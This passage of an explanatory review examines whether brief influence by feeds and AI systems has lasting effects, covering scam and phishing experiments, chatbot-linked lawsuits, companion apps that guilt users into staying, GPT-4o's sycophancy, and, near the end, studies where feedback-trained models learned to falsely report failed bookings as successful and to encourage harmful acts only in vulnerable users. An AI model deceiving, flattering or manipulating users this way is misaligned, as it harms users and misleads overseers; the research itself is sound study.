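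Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users whose feeds could get this boost with 100,000 whose feeds could not. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. The campaign backfired, with late-night use nearly 15% higher and total use 2% higher in the first group during that week. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher, about a quarter of the original effect. The effect on total use was no longer detectable after six weeks.

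The researchers think the reminders revealed an interest in celebrities and related entertainment that the algorithm had underestimated. Once people watched the reminders, the algorithm recommended more of what celebrity fans tend to like. Games, for example, rose from 3.9% of recommendations to about 4.1% and stayed there for the next eight weeks. On this account, the effect lasted because the algorithm kept a record of how people had responded, whether or not they remembered the reminder.

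The experiment gives good evidence that late-night use rose and stayed higher, but the explanation is less certain. An algorithm reacts to any change in viewing, so the recommendations would also have shifted if people had started staying up later for some other reason. People did not watch more live broadcasts, which the campaign did not affect. This supports Luo and colleagues' explanation, because people who had simply become more inclined to stay up with the app might have watched more of those too. To separate the two explanations, the platform would have had to stop the algorithm from learning for some users.

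### Weeks, years and other platforms

Experiments that find no effect over a few weeks can't rule out an effect over years. If a feed moved opinions by 0.01 standard deviations every seven weeks, these experiments would probably not detect it. Over five years, the total would be 0.37 standard deviations if none of it faded. That assumption may be unrealistic, since most of the effect of political advertising disappears within days. But unlike a campaign, a feed doesn't stop, so new influence could replace what fades.

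Experiments on individuals also miss effects that appear only when a whole platform changes. Someone whose feed hides angry posts still has friends who read them, and still follows people who write them because anger gets attention. If a platform stopped rewarding anger for everyone, people might start writing different posts. Stray and colleagues expect this would increase the effect of their alternative feeds, but experiments on individuals can't test that.

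An effect found on one platform may not occur on others. The experiment on X took place several months after Elon Musk bought the company, and Gauthier and colleagues warn that the effects depend on the owner's preferences. The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. An algorithm that promoted both sides' posts equally might produce no average shift, even if it moved many people in opposite directions.

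The same change to a feed can have different effects on different platforms. Stray and colleagues' alternative feeds reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit by a fraction of a minute a day, but increased it on X. The effect may also depend on timing. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) used data on who had reposted whom to simulate a switch to a chronological feed. Engagement rose in about a third of the months and fell in the others, so an experiment of a few weeks could have found either result, depending on when it began.

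## Can a brief influence have lasting consequences?

A brief influence can have lasting consequences because it only has to last until the person acts. Someone who sends their savings to a fraudster has lost the money even if they realise their mistake an hour later. The evidence is strongest for subscriptions, where people often go on paying for things they have stopped using. How often AI systems cause harm this way is much less clear, because the experiments on AI scams are small and the courts have not yet decided the cases over deaths linked to chatbots.

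In all these cases of lock-in, the consequences outlast the influence, but for different reasons:

| Why the consequences last | Example | What could end them |
|---|---|---|
| The act can't be undone | A payment to a fraudster, self-harm | Nothing, or at best compensation |
| The act renews itself | A subscription, a default setting | Noticing it and cancelling |
| The act changes later influences | Joining a group, breaking with a friend | Leaving the group, repairing the friendship |

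A single decision can have more than one lasting consequence. A person who borrows money to give to a fraudster can't get the money back and has to make loan repayments every month.

### A week of texting with strangers

In a romance-investment scam, fraudsters befriend or court someone online for weeks, then persuade them to put money into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether an AI could win people's trust as well as a human. They told volunteers, mostly from a university community, that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted with two strangers, a trained member of the university's staff and an AI, for at least 15 minutes a day each over seven days. The volunteers did not know that an AI was involved. The conversations stayed platonic, and on the last day both partners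 asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

The results cover only 22 people, because 10 of the 32 who enrolled dropped out. Overall, they trusted the AI more than the human partner, and a gap that large would arise less than 1% of the time if people trusted both equally. The AI did best on emotional trust, while its lead on reliability was not statistically significant. Forty-six percent of participants installed the app the AI recommended, compared with 18% for the human partner.

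The difference in trust is better supported than the difference in compliance. About ten people agreed to the AI's request and four to the human's. Because the same 22 people received both requests, this difference would be significant in an exact test only if everyone who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, and some people may just have found the productivity app more useful. Gressel and colleagues add that the AI might not do better than real fraudsters, who have far more practice than university staff with six hours of training.

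The experiment ended when the researchers told participants the truth, so it can't show how long the trust would have lasted. A fraudster only needs the trust to last until the victim pays. But installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings, and the volunteers had agreed to keep talking, whereas most targets of a real scam can stop replying.

Criminals already use AI in these scams. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations. Most were low-level workers, many of them forced into the job by traffickers. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards mentioned using AI in their daily work, for example to translate or draft messages. The researchers heard of no scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said the main obstacle to full automation was that forced labour was still cheaper.

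### Phishing and the official fraud figures

A phishing email tries to get the reader to click a link or give away information, so it needs to fool them for only a few seconds. In 2024, Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues sent such emails to 101 volunteers. Personalised emails that an AI had produced on its own got 54% of recipients to click the link, the same share as emails by human experts, compared with 12% for a generic phishing email. In a later study of 108 older volunteers, about 11% clicked. The 2024 result shows that an AI can match an expert at much lower cost, but the comparison with generic emails doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of personalisation. Each group in that study also had only about 25 people, and clicking a link doesn't necessarily lead to a loss.

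Official statistics count real losses but can't show how many of them AI caused. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of $20.877 billion in losses in 2025, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The 22,364 complaints that referred to AI made up 2% of all complaints and accounted for about $893 million, or 4% of the losses. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) reports that these complaints included investment scams, impersonation and fake technical support. Across all complaints, the center lists $8.6 billion in losses to investment fraud and $929 million to romance and similar confidence scams.

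The FBI thinks the AI figures may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims often cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote the messages they received. Some may also wrongly blame AI.

The average loss in a complaint that mentioned AI was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. This difference doesn't show that AI makes fraud more effective. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, and they tend to cost victims a great deal whoever writes the messages. To measure AI's contribution, we would need to know how much the same victims would have lost to a fraudster who didn't use AI, and we can't learn that from complaints.

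### Deaths and violence linked to chatbots

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which makes a company responsible for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. By 1 December 2026, a San Francisco judge was handling 33 coordinated suits against the company, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

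One of these cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor, introduced dark ideas unprompted, romanticised death, and kept the conversation going when he expressed suicidal thoughts. His father told KQED that Mathias came to believe someone with his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

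Other suits are not about persuasion. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that in October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over a plan for reducing her medication, which they allege ChatGPT designed. If the allegation is true, bad advice had an irreversible result, whether or not ChatGPT manipulated her.

Families suing over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, accuse OpenAI of negligence for not telling the authorities about the shooter's account, which the company had flagged for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). They also allege that ChatGPT was dangerously defective. Plaintiffs in later suits claim that public relations officials overruled the company's safety team, a claim OpenAI disputes (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). A finding that OpenAI should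 have warned the police would not show that ChatGPT changed what the shooter did.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 with broader claims, after Florida filed a similar suit in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. They also cite ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged. A state could probably win on the safety claims without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

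The courts have so far dealt mostly with preliminary questions. Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the families, explains in its *Case Update* that the order to coordinate the California cases centralises pretrial work. The order does not decide whether the families' claims are true. In a federal case over a murder-suicide, a judge rejected OpenAI's argument that the suit was too similar to one in a state court, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has also asked a court to dismiss a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned.

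A central dispute in the California cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because strict product liability applies only to products. OpenAI calls it a service. In an earlier case against Character.AI, a company that makes companion chatbots, a court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned its design, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). That case concerned the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and several other cases. Fortune (2026) reports that the filings contained no admission of liability. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost and publicity of a trial, so the settlement is weak evidence of what caused his death.

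None of these rulings or settlements establishes that a chatbot caused a death.

### Why causation is hard to show

As with the Claude logs, we can't know what the person would have done without the chatbot, because a single case has no control group. Someone already planning to end their life may seek out a chatbot that agrees with them, and the transcript would then look much the same whether or not the chatbot influenced what they did.

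ChatGPT also has so many users that some would inevitably die by suicide shortly after disturbing conversations with it, even if it had no effect on them. The encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI* cites a report in *Wired* that 1.2 million people, or 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, express suicidal thoughts or plans to it in a given week. That implies about 800 million weekly users. At the world's average suicide rate, roughly 70,000 of them would die by suicide each year.

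This can't reassure us much. By the same arithmetic, if ChatGPT raised the rate by 1%, about 700 more people would die each year, and nobody could reliably identify them among the other 70,000. ChatGPT could also lower the rate by persuading people to seek help, but those people would not appear in any lawsuit, and lawyers have good reason to choose the cases with the worst transcripts.

Individual cases can still provide some evidence. If a chatbot raised the subject of death before the user did, or argued against telling a parent, it is less likely that the user was only looking for agreement. This is why the Habib family's allegation that ChatGPT introduced dark ideas unprompted matters. Courts also require less than scientific certainty. In a Californian negligence case, the family generally has to show that the company's conduct was more likely than not a substantial factor in the harm,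 even if there were other factors.

Developers could learn more by giving a new safeguard to randomly chosen users first, then comparing how many people with and without it later show signs of a crisis. This would measure the safeguard's average effect but would not establish what happened to any one person. It would also miss people who stopped using the chatbot, including those who died.

Suicide is perhaps the clearest case in which a passing state of mind has a permanent result. Long-term studies find that about nine in ten people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. A chatbot that encourages someone to attempt suicide during a crisis could therefore do irreversible harm even if it changes their outlook for only a day. A chatbot could also save someone's life by helping them get through a crisis.

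### Subscriptions and inattention

Subscriptions provide much better evidence of lock-in, although none of it comes from experiments with AI. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier analysed the records of 7,752 members of three American health clubs. People with a monthly contract went so rarely that they paid more than $17 a visit on average, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. Those who cancelled had typically waited more than two months after their last visit.

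These members might have kept paying because they still hoped to start exercising again, rather than because they forgot. DellaVigna and Malmendier attribute much of the result to overconfidence. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney isolated the effect of inattention using payment card records for ten popular services. When a bank replaces a customer's card, the customer often has to enter the new details to keep a subscription, and so has to think about whether they still want it. Cancellations rose sharply in the months when cards were replaced. The researchers estimated that inattention raised the sellers' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service.

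A short conversation could have a much larger effect if it leads people into a subscription that renews automatically. Suppose a chatbot talks 100 people into a service that costs $15 a month, and all of them lose interest within a week. If everyone cancelled before the second payment, they would lose $1,500 in total. If only 10% of the remaining subscribers cancelled after each payment, they would make ten payments on average and lose $15,000 in total. The chatbot is equally persuasive in both cases, so the whole difference comes from how easily people notice the charge and cancel.

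The experiment on sponsored books suggests that an AI could get people to take the first step, but the participants were choosing a free book and might have been more careful about a monthly charge. In a large experiment with a European newspaper, Klaus Miller and colleagues found that about a quarter to a third fewer readers accepted a trial offer if it renewed automatically, apparently because many people know that they forget to cancel.

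Inattention can also preserve good decisions. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company where 86% of automatically enrolled employees participated in the pension plan, compared with 49% of those hired the year before, who had to sign up themselves. If a chatbot persuaded someone to set up a monthly payment into a savings account, the same inertia would help keep the payments going.

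### Acts that lead to further influence

A single act can also expose a person to new influences, which may change them more than the original conversation did. The people who signed petitions after talking to an AI agreed to receive emails from the campaign, and some users of X followed new accounts that its algorithm had shown them.

Cutting off a source of influence could matter just as much. Some of Claude's users regretted sending personal messages it had written for them. If such a message ends a friendship, the user loses someone who might have disagreed with the chatbot next time. But nobody has shown that this is common, and in the three-week trial, people who used an agreeable chatbot spent as much time with others as people who used a neutral one.

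A public commitment can work in a similar way. Someone who announces on social media that they have found the truth about vaccines will hear from people who agree, and will be embarrassed to back down. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, though, people who became more inclined to believe a theory after talking to the AI were not significantly more willing to support it publicly. It may be harder for an AI to get people to commit publicly than to change their private opinions.

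The later effects of a brief influence are difficult to study because they can reinforce or reverse the original change. A new contact may be a fraudster or a sceptical friend, and an angry reply may harden someone's opinion or make them reconsider. To measure these effects, researchers could have a chatbot persuade some randomly chosen participants to join an online group, then remove half of the new members a month later. If only those who stayed kept their new opinions, the group would be maintaining the change.

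### Is this behaviour change?

A sceptic could object that none of this is behaviour change in the usual sense. A fraud victim who never trusts a stranger online again has, if anything, changed in the opposite way to what the fraudster wanted. The people who gave more to charity after talking to an AI were not detectably more generous months later, although the charity kept the money they had given. Describing such cases as evidence that AI can reshape people's characters or values would be misleading.

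The objection is right about the word, but the harm is no smaller. A person can lose a house through one decision, and the loss will affect what they do every day afterwards. Whether they live differently because their psychology has changed or because they have less money matters little to them, but it matters a good deal to anyone trying to prevent the harm.

If the influence fades quickly, a delay can help. European Union law, for example, gives shoppers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, though this would help much less against an influence that lasted for months. The right also depends on people using it, and the research on subscriptions suggests that many won't. Ending contracts that customers don't confirm would protect inattentive people better than giving them a right to cancel. For payments to fraudsters, the delay has to come before the money leaves the account.

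Checking what a chatbot writes may do little against scams that rely on friendly conversation. Gressel and colleagues tested three widely used content filters on 250 artificial conversations from the trust-building part of a romance scam. The filters flagged at most 18.8% of them, and always for the wrong reason, such as mistaking a friendly joke for harassment. A bank can still notice an unusual transfer without knowing whether the messages before it looked suspicious or whether an AI wrote them.

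The distinction also affects how developers should test their models. A follow-up survey after a month is a sensible way to test whether an AI could shift opinion before an election that is some way off. It would miss most of the danger from a model that is good at getting people to hand over money today. To assess that danger, testers need to measure how many people take a harmful step, how much they lose by it and whether they can reverse it.

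## Does manipulation pay the manipulator in the long run?

Manipulation benefits the manipulator when people rarely notice it, when they can't easily leave, or when the manipulator can replace those who leave. It is more likely to backfire on a seller who needs the same customers for years. Researchers have measured the gains from manipulation by AI systems over minutes or days, but they have measured the later losses mostly by asking people what they would do.

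### When a lie is worth telling

Suppose a seller earns a profit of *h* from a customer every month by being honest. A lie would bring in an extra *g* this month, but the customer has a probability *d* of discovering it, and a customer who discovers the lie leaves for good. The seller values later profits less, multiplying them by δ (delta) for each month of waiting. If δ is 0.9, a dollar next month is worth 90 cents today.

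By losing the customer, the seller loses all the honest profits from next month onwards:

δh + δ²h + δ³h + … = δh ÷ (1 − δ)

The seller loses this amount only if the customer finds out, so the expected cost of the lie is *d* times as much. Lying therefore pays when

g > dδh ÷ (1 − δ)

With *h* = 1 and δ = 0.9, the customer's future business is worth 9. If the customer has a 10% chance of noticing a lie, the lie pays when it brings in more than 0.9, which is less than a month's honest profit. If the chance is 80%, the lie has to bring in more than 7.2. The same condition applies to a seller who lies every month until the customer notices.

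Impatience makes lying more attractive. If δ is 0.5, perhaps because the company may soon go bankrupt, the threshold at an 80% chance of discovery falls from 7.2 to 0.8. Slow discovery has a similar effect. If δ is 0.9 but the customer finds out ten months late, the threshold falls from 7.2 to about 2.5.

The formula assumes that the seller can't replace a lost customer. If finding an equally good replacement costs half a month's profit, the threshold at an 80% chance of discovery is only 0.36. Romance scammers are an extreme case because they never expected honest business from their victims, so the only risk they face is from the police.

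It also assumes that people leave when they discover a lie. Some may stay because a chatbot holds years of their conversations, or because their employer chose it. If only one in ten of those who find out leave, the threshold falls from 7.2 to 0.72. Fines push the threshold back up. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle American regulators' claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel.

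Nobody has measured all these quantities for an AI system. In the bookshop experiment, few people noticed the chatbot's bias, and few gave up their book after learning the truth. This suggests that the chance of discovery can be low and that a manipulator may lose little if discovered.

### Influencing someone who knows your motives

A persuader can sometimes gain without telling any lie that the other person could discover. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge knows what the prosecutor wants and knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. She reasons perfectly about probabilities and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

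Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. An investigation that always revealed the truth would get the prosecutor convictions in 30% of cases. But the prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, and can design an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones.

Out of 100 defendants, this investigation implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An implicated defendant is therefore as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts all 60, even though she knows how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation.

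The judge gains nothing from the evidence. She decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones, but she would also have been right in 70 if she had acquitted everyone. The prosecutor gets 60 convictions instead of none, and 30 of the people convicted are innocent. The judge's beliefs are still correct on average, because she thinks guilt is 50% likely in 60 cases and impossible in 40, which averages to the true rate of 30%.

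It is doubtful whether this counts as manipulation, since the judge reasons correctly. But it shows that someone who selects evidence for their own benefit isn't always harmed by being found out. A shopping assistant could do something similar by comparing products only on tests that most of the sponsored ones pass.

The result depends on the prosecutor having to report whatever the investigation finds. A prosecutor who could hide unwelcome results would claim that every defendant was guilty, and a rational judge would then ignore the claims. People who use a chatbot usually can't see what it has left out, so they have to decide whether to trust it.

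### Building up trust and cashing it in

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who has to decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser can prove reliable only through actions, so even a selfish adviser has a reason to give accurate and useful information for a while and then, in some situations, to exploit the reputation this has earned.

By the formula above, an adviser with a threshold of 7.2 will tell the truth when a lie would bring in 1 or 2, and lie when it would bring in 10. A long record of good advice about small purchases is therefore weak evidence about what the adviser will do with someone's life savings. Dezfouli and colleagues' program learned a version of this strategy in the trust game, repaying generously at first and keeping everything in the last round.

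A manipulator who deals with each person only once can still have a reputation to protect. *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) sets out the simplest models of reputation, in which one long-lasting player meets a series of opponents who each play briefly. The long-lasting player's reputation is the current opponent's belief about what kind of player they are facing. New customers can avoid a dishonest seller only if they can learn something about how the seller treated earlier ones.

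How much they learn makes a difference. *Persuasion for the Long-Run* (Best and Quigley, 2016) found that concern for future credibility can fully replace the rule that forces the prosecutor to report everything, but only if the persuader's best strategy under such a rule is honest. The version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, *Persuasion for the long run*, adds that the form of the public record matters. If everyone can see all the feedback, persuaders often have to suffer punishments that reduce their gains in order to stay believable. If the record shows only rough summary statistics, as on many websites, they can do as well as the prosecutor without those losses. An average rating leaves room for some bad recommendations, as long as the good ones keep the average high enough.

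A bad reputation can also remove the reason to be honest. Levine (2021) studies a "trap" in which someone with a good reputation stays honest to keep it, while someone with a bad one has little to gain from honesty because few people will give them a chance to show it.

People seem to protect their credibility when money is at stake. In an experiment by Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), *Fool Me Once*, leaders knew more than their followers about how an investment would turn out, and often gained more from it than the followers did. The leaders sometimes held back potentially profitable advice to invest so that followers would be more likely to believe them on other occasions.

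### What people do after discovering a lie

In the formula, discovery ends the relationship, but people sometimes forgive. In *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006), 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds of a trust game. In each round, the participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to return.

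The partner did not exist. The researchers had decided in advance that participants would get back nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Before each of the first two rounds, half of the participants received a handwritten note with a false promise to return $12.

The false promises worked at first. In the second round, people who had received them passed the money 35 percentage points more often than people who had received no messages, although the partner had already broken one promise. By the third round the advantage had disappeared. As the partner began to behave well, the people who had received no messages regained much more trust than those who had been deceived. The deceived people passed the money 15 points less often in the fourth round, 30 points less often in the fifth and 36 points less often in the sixth.

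A real partner who behaved this way would have gained about $6.30 per person from the false promises in the second round (35% of $18), then lost about $7.30 in the fourth to sixth rounds (81% of $9, where 81% is the sum of the three rounds' differences). Lying probably also brought in some money in the first round, so the liar would have roughly broken even by the sixth. Lying would have been profitable in a shorter game and unprofitable in a longer one.

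Deception also made later promises less effective at increasing trust. A new promise before the third round increased trust by 58 points among people whom the partner had treated badly without lying, but by only about 7 points among people who had received the false promises. An apology without a promise had little effect on either group.

These figures are rough because each group had only 30 to 39 people. Participants in the experiment always discovered any deception, which hurt the liar, but they also saw their partner's later good behaviour even if they had refused to pass any money. Outside the laboratory, someone who has walked away from a dishonest seller won't see the seller reform.

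*How Implicit Beliefs Influence Trust Recovery* reports that people who think moral character can change are more likely to trust someone again after an apology and good behaviour. A simple message was enough to make people lean towards either view, so a manipulator could encourage the belief that character can change. It is unclear how this applies to chatbots. A company can announce that it has replaced the model that misled people, which a human liar can't do, but users may blame the company rather than the model.

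### Advertising and dark patterns

The best long-run evidence on pushing customers too hard comes from advertising. Adverts needn't be manipulative, but they involve the same trade-off as manipulation, because each extra advert brings in money now and may drive people away later. For *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2018), Jason Huang, David Reiley and Nickolai Riabov randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners of the music service Pandora to different numbers of adverts per hour for 21 months.

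People who heard more adverts listened less, and the effect grew over time. After 21 months it was three times as large as a company would have found by testing its adverts for only a month. More adverts also led more people to pay for the advert-free version, which made up for some of the loss.

Google reached a similar conclusion about its search engine. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) showed that people who see poor adverts learn to ignore adverts. Partly because of this research, Google halved the number of adverts in its search results on phones. In both cases, the company found that restraint could be good for business, but only after running experiments designed to detect slow changes in behaviour.

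Dark patterns are interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. Examples in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) include buttons that shame people for declining an offer, with labels such as "No, I like paying full price", and websites that let people delete an account only from a desktop computer.

Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested such designs in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021) by offering Americans a dubious identity-protection service. Mild dark patterns more than doubled the share of people who accepted, and aggressive ones almost quadrupled it. The aggressive versions made people angry, but the mild ones caused no noticeable backlash. A company that wants to keep its customers might therefore do best with mild manipulation rather than none.

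### Companion apps that won't say goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues found the same pattern in AI companions, chatbots that companies market as friends or partners. Many users say goodbye before they leave, which gives the app a chance to keep them from going. The researchers tested six apps by having GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations with each and say goodbye after four exchanges.

Flourish, a wellness companion app, never responded manipulatively. The other five apps did in 37.4% of cases, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies made the user feel guilty, some ignored the goodbye, and some described the companion physically holding the user back.

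To test whether this works, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could then leave or keep talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies in an exchange with an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Time people stayed | Messages they sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
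|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to leave | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people talking, but not because people enjoyed it. Of 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were just being polite to the machine. The physical threat made people angry, so they sent more messages, mostly brief protests. The promise of "one more thing" made people curious. In a third experiment, this promise worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't need an established relationship.

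The clingy and threatening replies left people's intentions to leave 24 to 28 points higher than a neutral goodbye did, and made people more inclined to warn others about the app. The reply that kept people longest did not detectably increase either. People still rated that reply as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, so recognising manipulation is evidently not enough to make them want to leave.

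These results can't show whether manipulative goodbyes benefit the company in the long run. The gain is about a minute of extra conversation on one occasion, and it might disappear when users learn that the companion never has anything important to add. The only evidence of harm to the company is what people said they intended to do about an imaginary app, and De Freitas and colleagues did not follow real users to see who cancelled.

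There is better evidence that companion apps can benefit from pursuing engagement in general. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Robert Irvine and colleagues at Chai describe choosing the replies that a second model predicted would keep people talking. In tests with groups of 10,000 new users, the share who kept coming back rose by more than 30%. Some of those replies may have been more entertaining, so this doesn't show that manipulation caused the increase. Chai also had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five apps that used them.

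### The flattering version of ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, praise users extravagantly and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one likely cause was that the company had begun to reward the model during training for replies that got a thumbs-up from users.

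*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation for *The New York Times*, reports that when OpenAI tested a new version of ChatGPT with a small number of users, they liked it and were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day. Some of the staff who try out each model thought that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI sided with the users and released it.

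The public reaction was much worse. Users complained loudly, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*). OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday and started restoring the previous version on Monday. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

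Later events make it less clear that the flattery hurt OpenAI more than it helped. The version that OpenAI restored was also quite flattering, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and it remained the default until August. During that period some users talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day and lost touch with reality. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with it, of whom nine were hospitalised and three died. ChatGPT nevertheless grew from about 500 million weekly users in the spring to 800 million by the autumn. Flattery may have had little to do with that growth, but it evidently didn't drive away enough people to stop it.

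In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered people less and did more to challenge delusions. Many users protested, and OpenAI soon restored the old model for paying customers. Some objected because the change had disrupted their work, as Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes. Others missed GPT-4o's warmth and felt they had lost a friend.

In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

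OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). That figure understates how many people liked the model, because most users were on the free version and could no longer select it. Small (2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it. Some users tried to build their own copies, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026).

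The formula fits these users poorly because it assumes that people leave when they discover the manipulation. Many of GPT-4o's admirers had heard that it flattered users and wanted it anyway. In experiments, too, people trust a flattering chatbot more and prefer to keep using it. The episode brought OpenAI bad publicity and lawsuits, but the people who suffered most were a small minority of users, and a company that tracks only how many users return will hardly notice them.

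### Learning whom to manipulate

Training on users' approval can also lead a model to treat some people differently from others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to write more replies like those that got a thumbs-up and fewer like those that got a thumbs-down.

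Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking system always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged them to give in, so the model learned to encourage them.

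The researchers then made the second setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward encouragement, while the rest preferred good advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% from what it knew about them, encouraged only those users, and gave everyone else sensible advice. It passed standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

The chance of discovery differs from person to person, which is a serious problem for the argument that honesty is the best policy. In the earlier example, where *h* is 1 and δ is 0.9, a lie that brings in 1 is unprofitable with someone who has an 80% chance of noticing, since the threshold is 7.2, but profitable with someone who has a 5% chance, for whom the threshold is 0.45. A company could earn a good reputation by being honest with nearly everyone and still profit from deceiving the few who are least likely to notice.

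As with recommendation algorithms, nobody at the company has to plan this. Training a model on ratings of single replies gives no weight to whether the user comes back next month, as if δ were zero, so it rewards any lie that improves the rating. Williams and colleagues mostly trained models on conversations of one or two turns. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but the training became unstable, so their results don't show what a model would learn from feedback collected over months. It might learn to avoid lies that users eventually discover, or it might learn to make users dependent.

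Two remedies had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data did little to reduce the model's encouragement of harmful acts, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. The other remedy used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the data. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model began to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. This is harder to detect than a false confirmation, which the traveller would have discovered at the airport.

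The study's main weakness is that the researchers decided how the simulated users would react, including that some would reward harmful advice. The study shows that a model can learn to find and exploit such people, but not how many exist. Some evidence from real people comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), in which Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval and had people check the answers under time pressure. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks, so the checkers approved more wrong answers.

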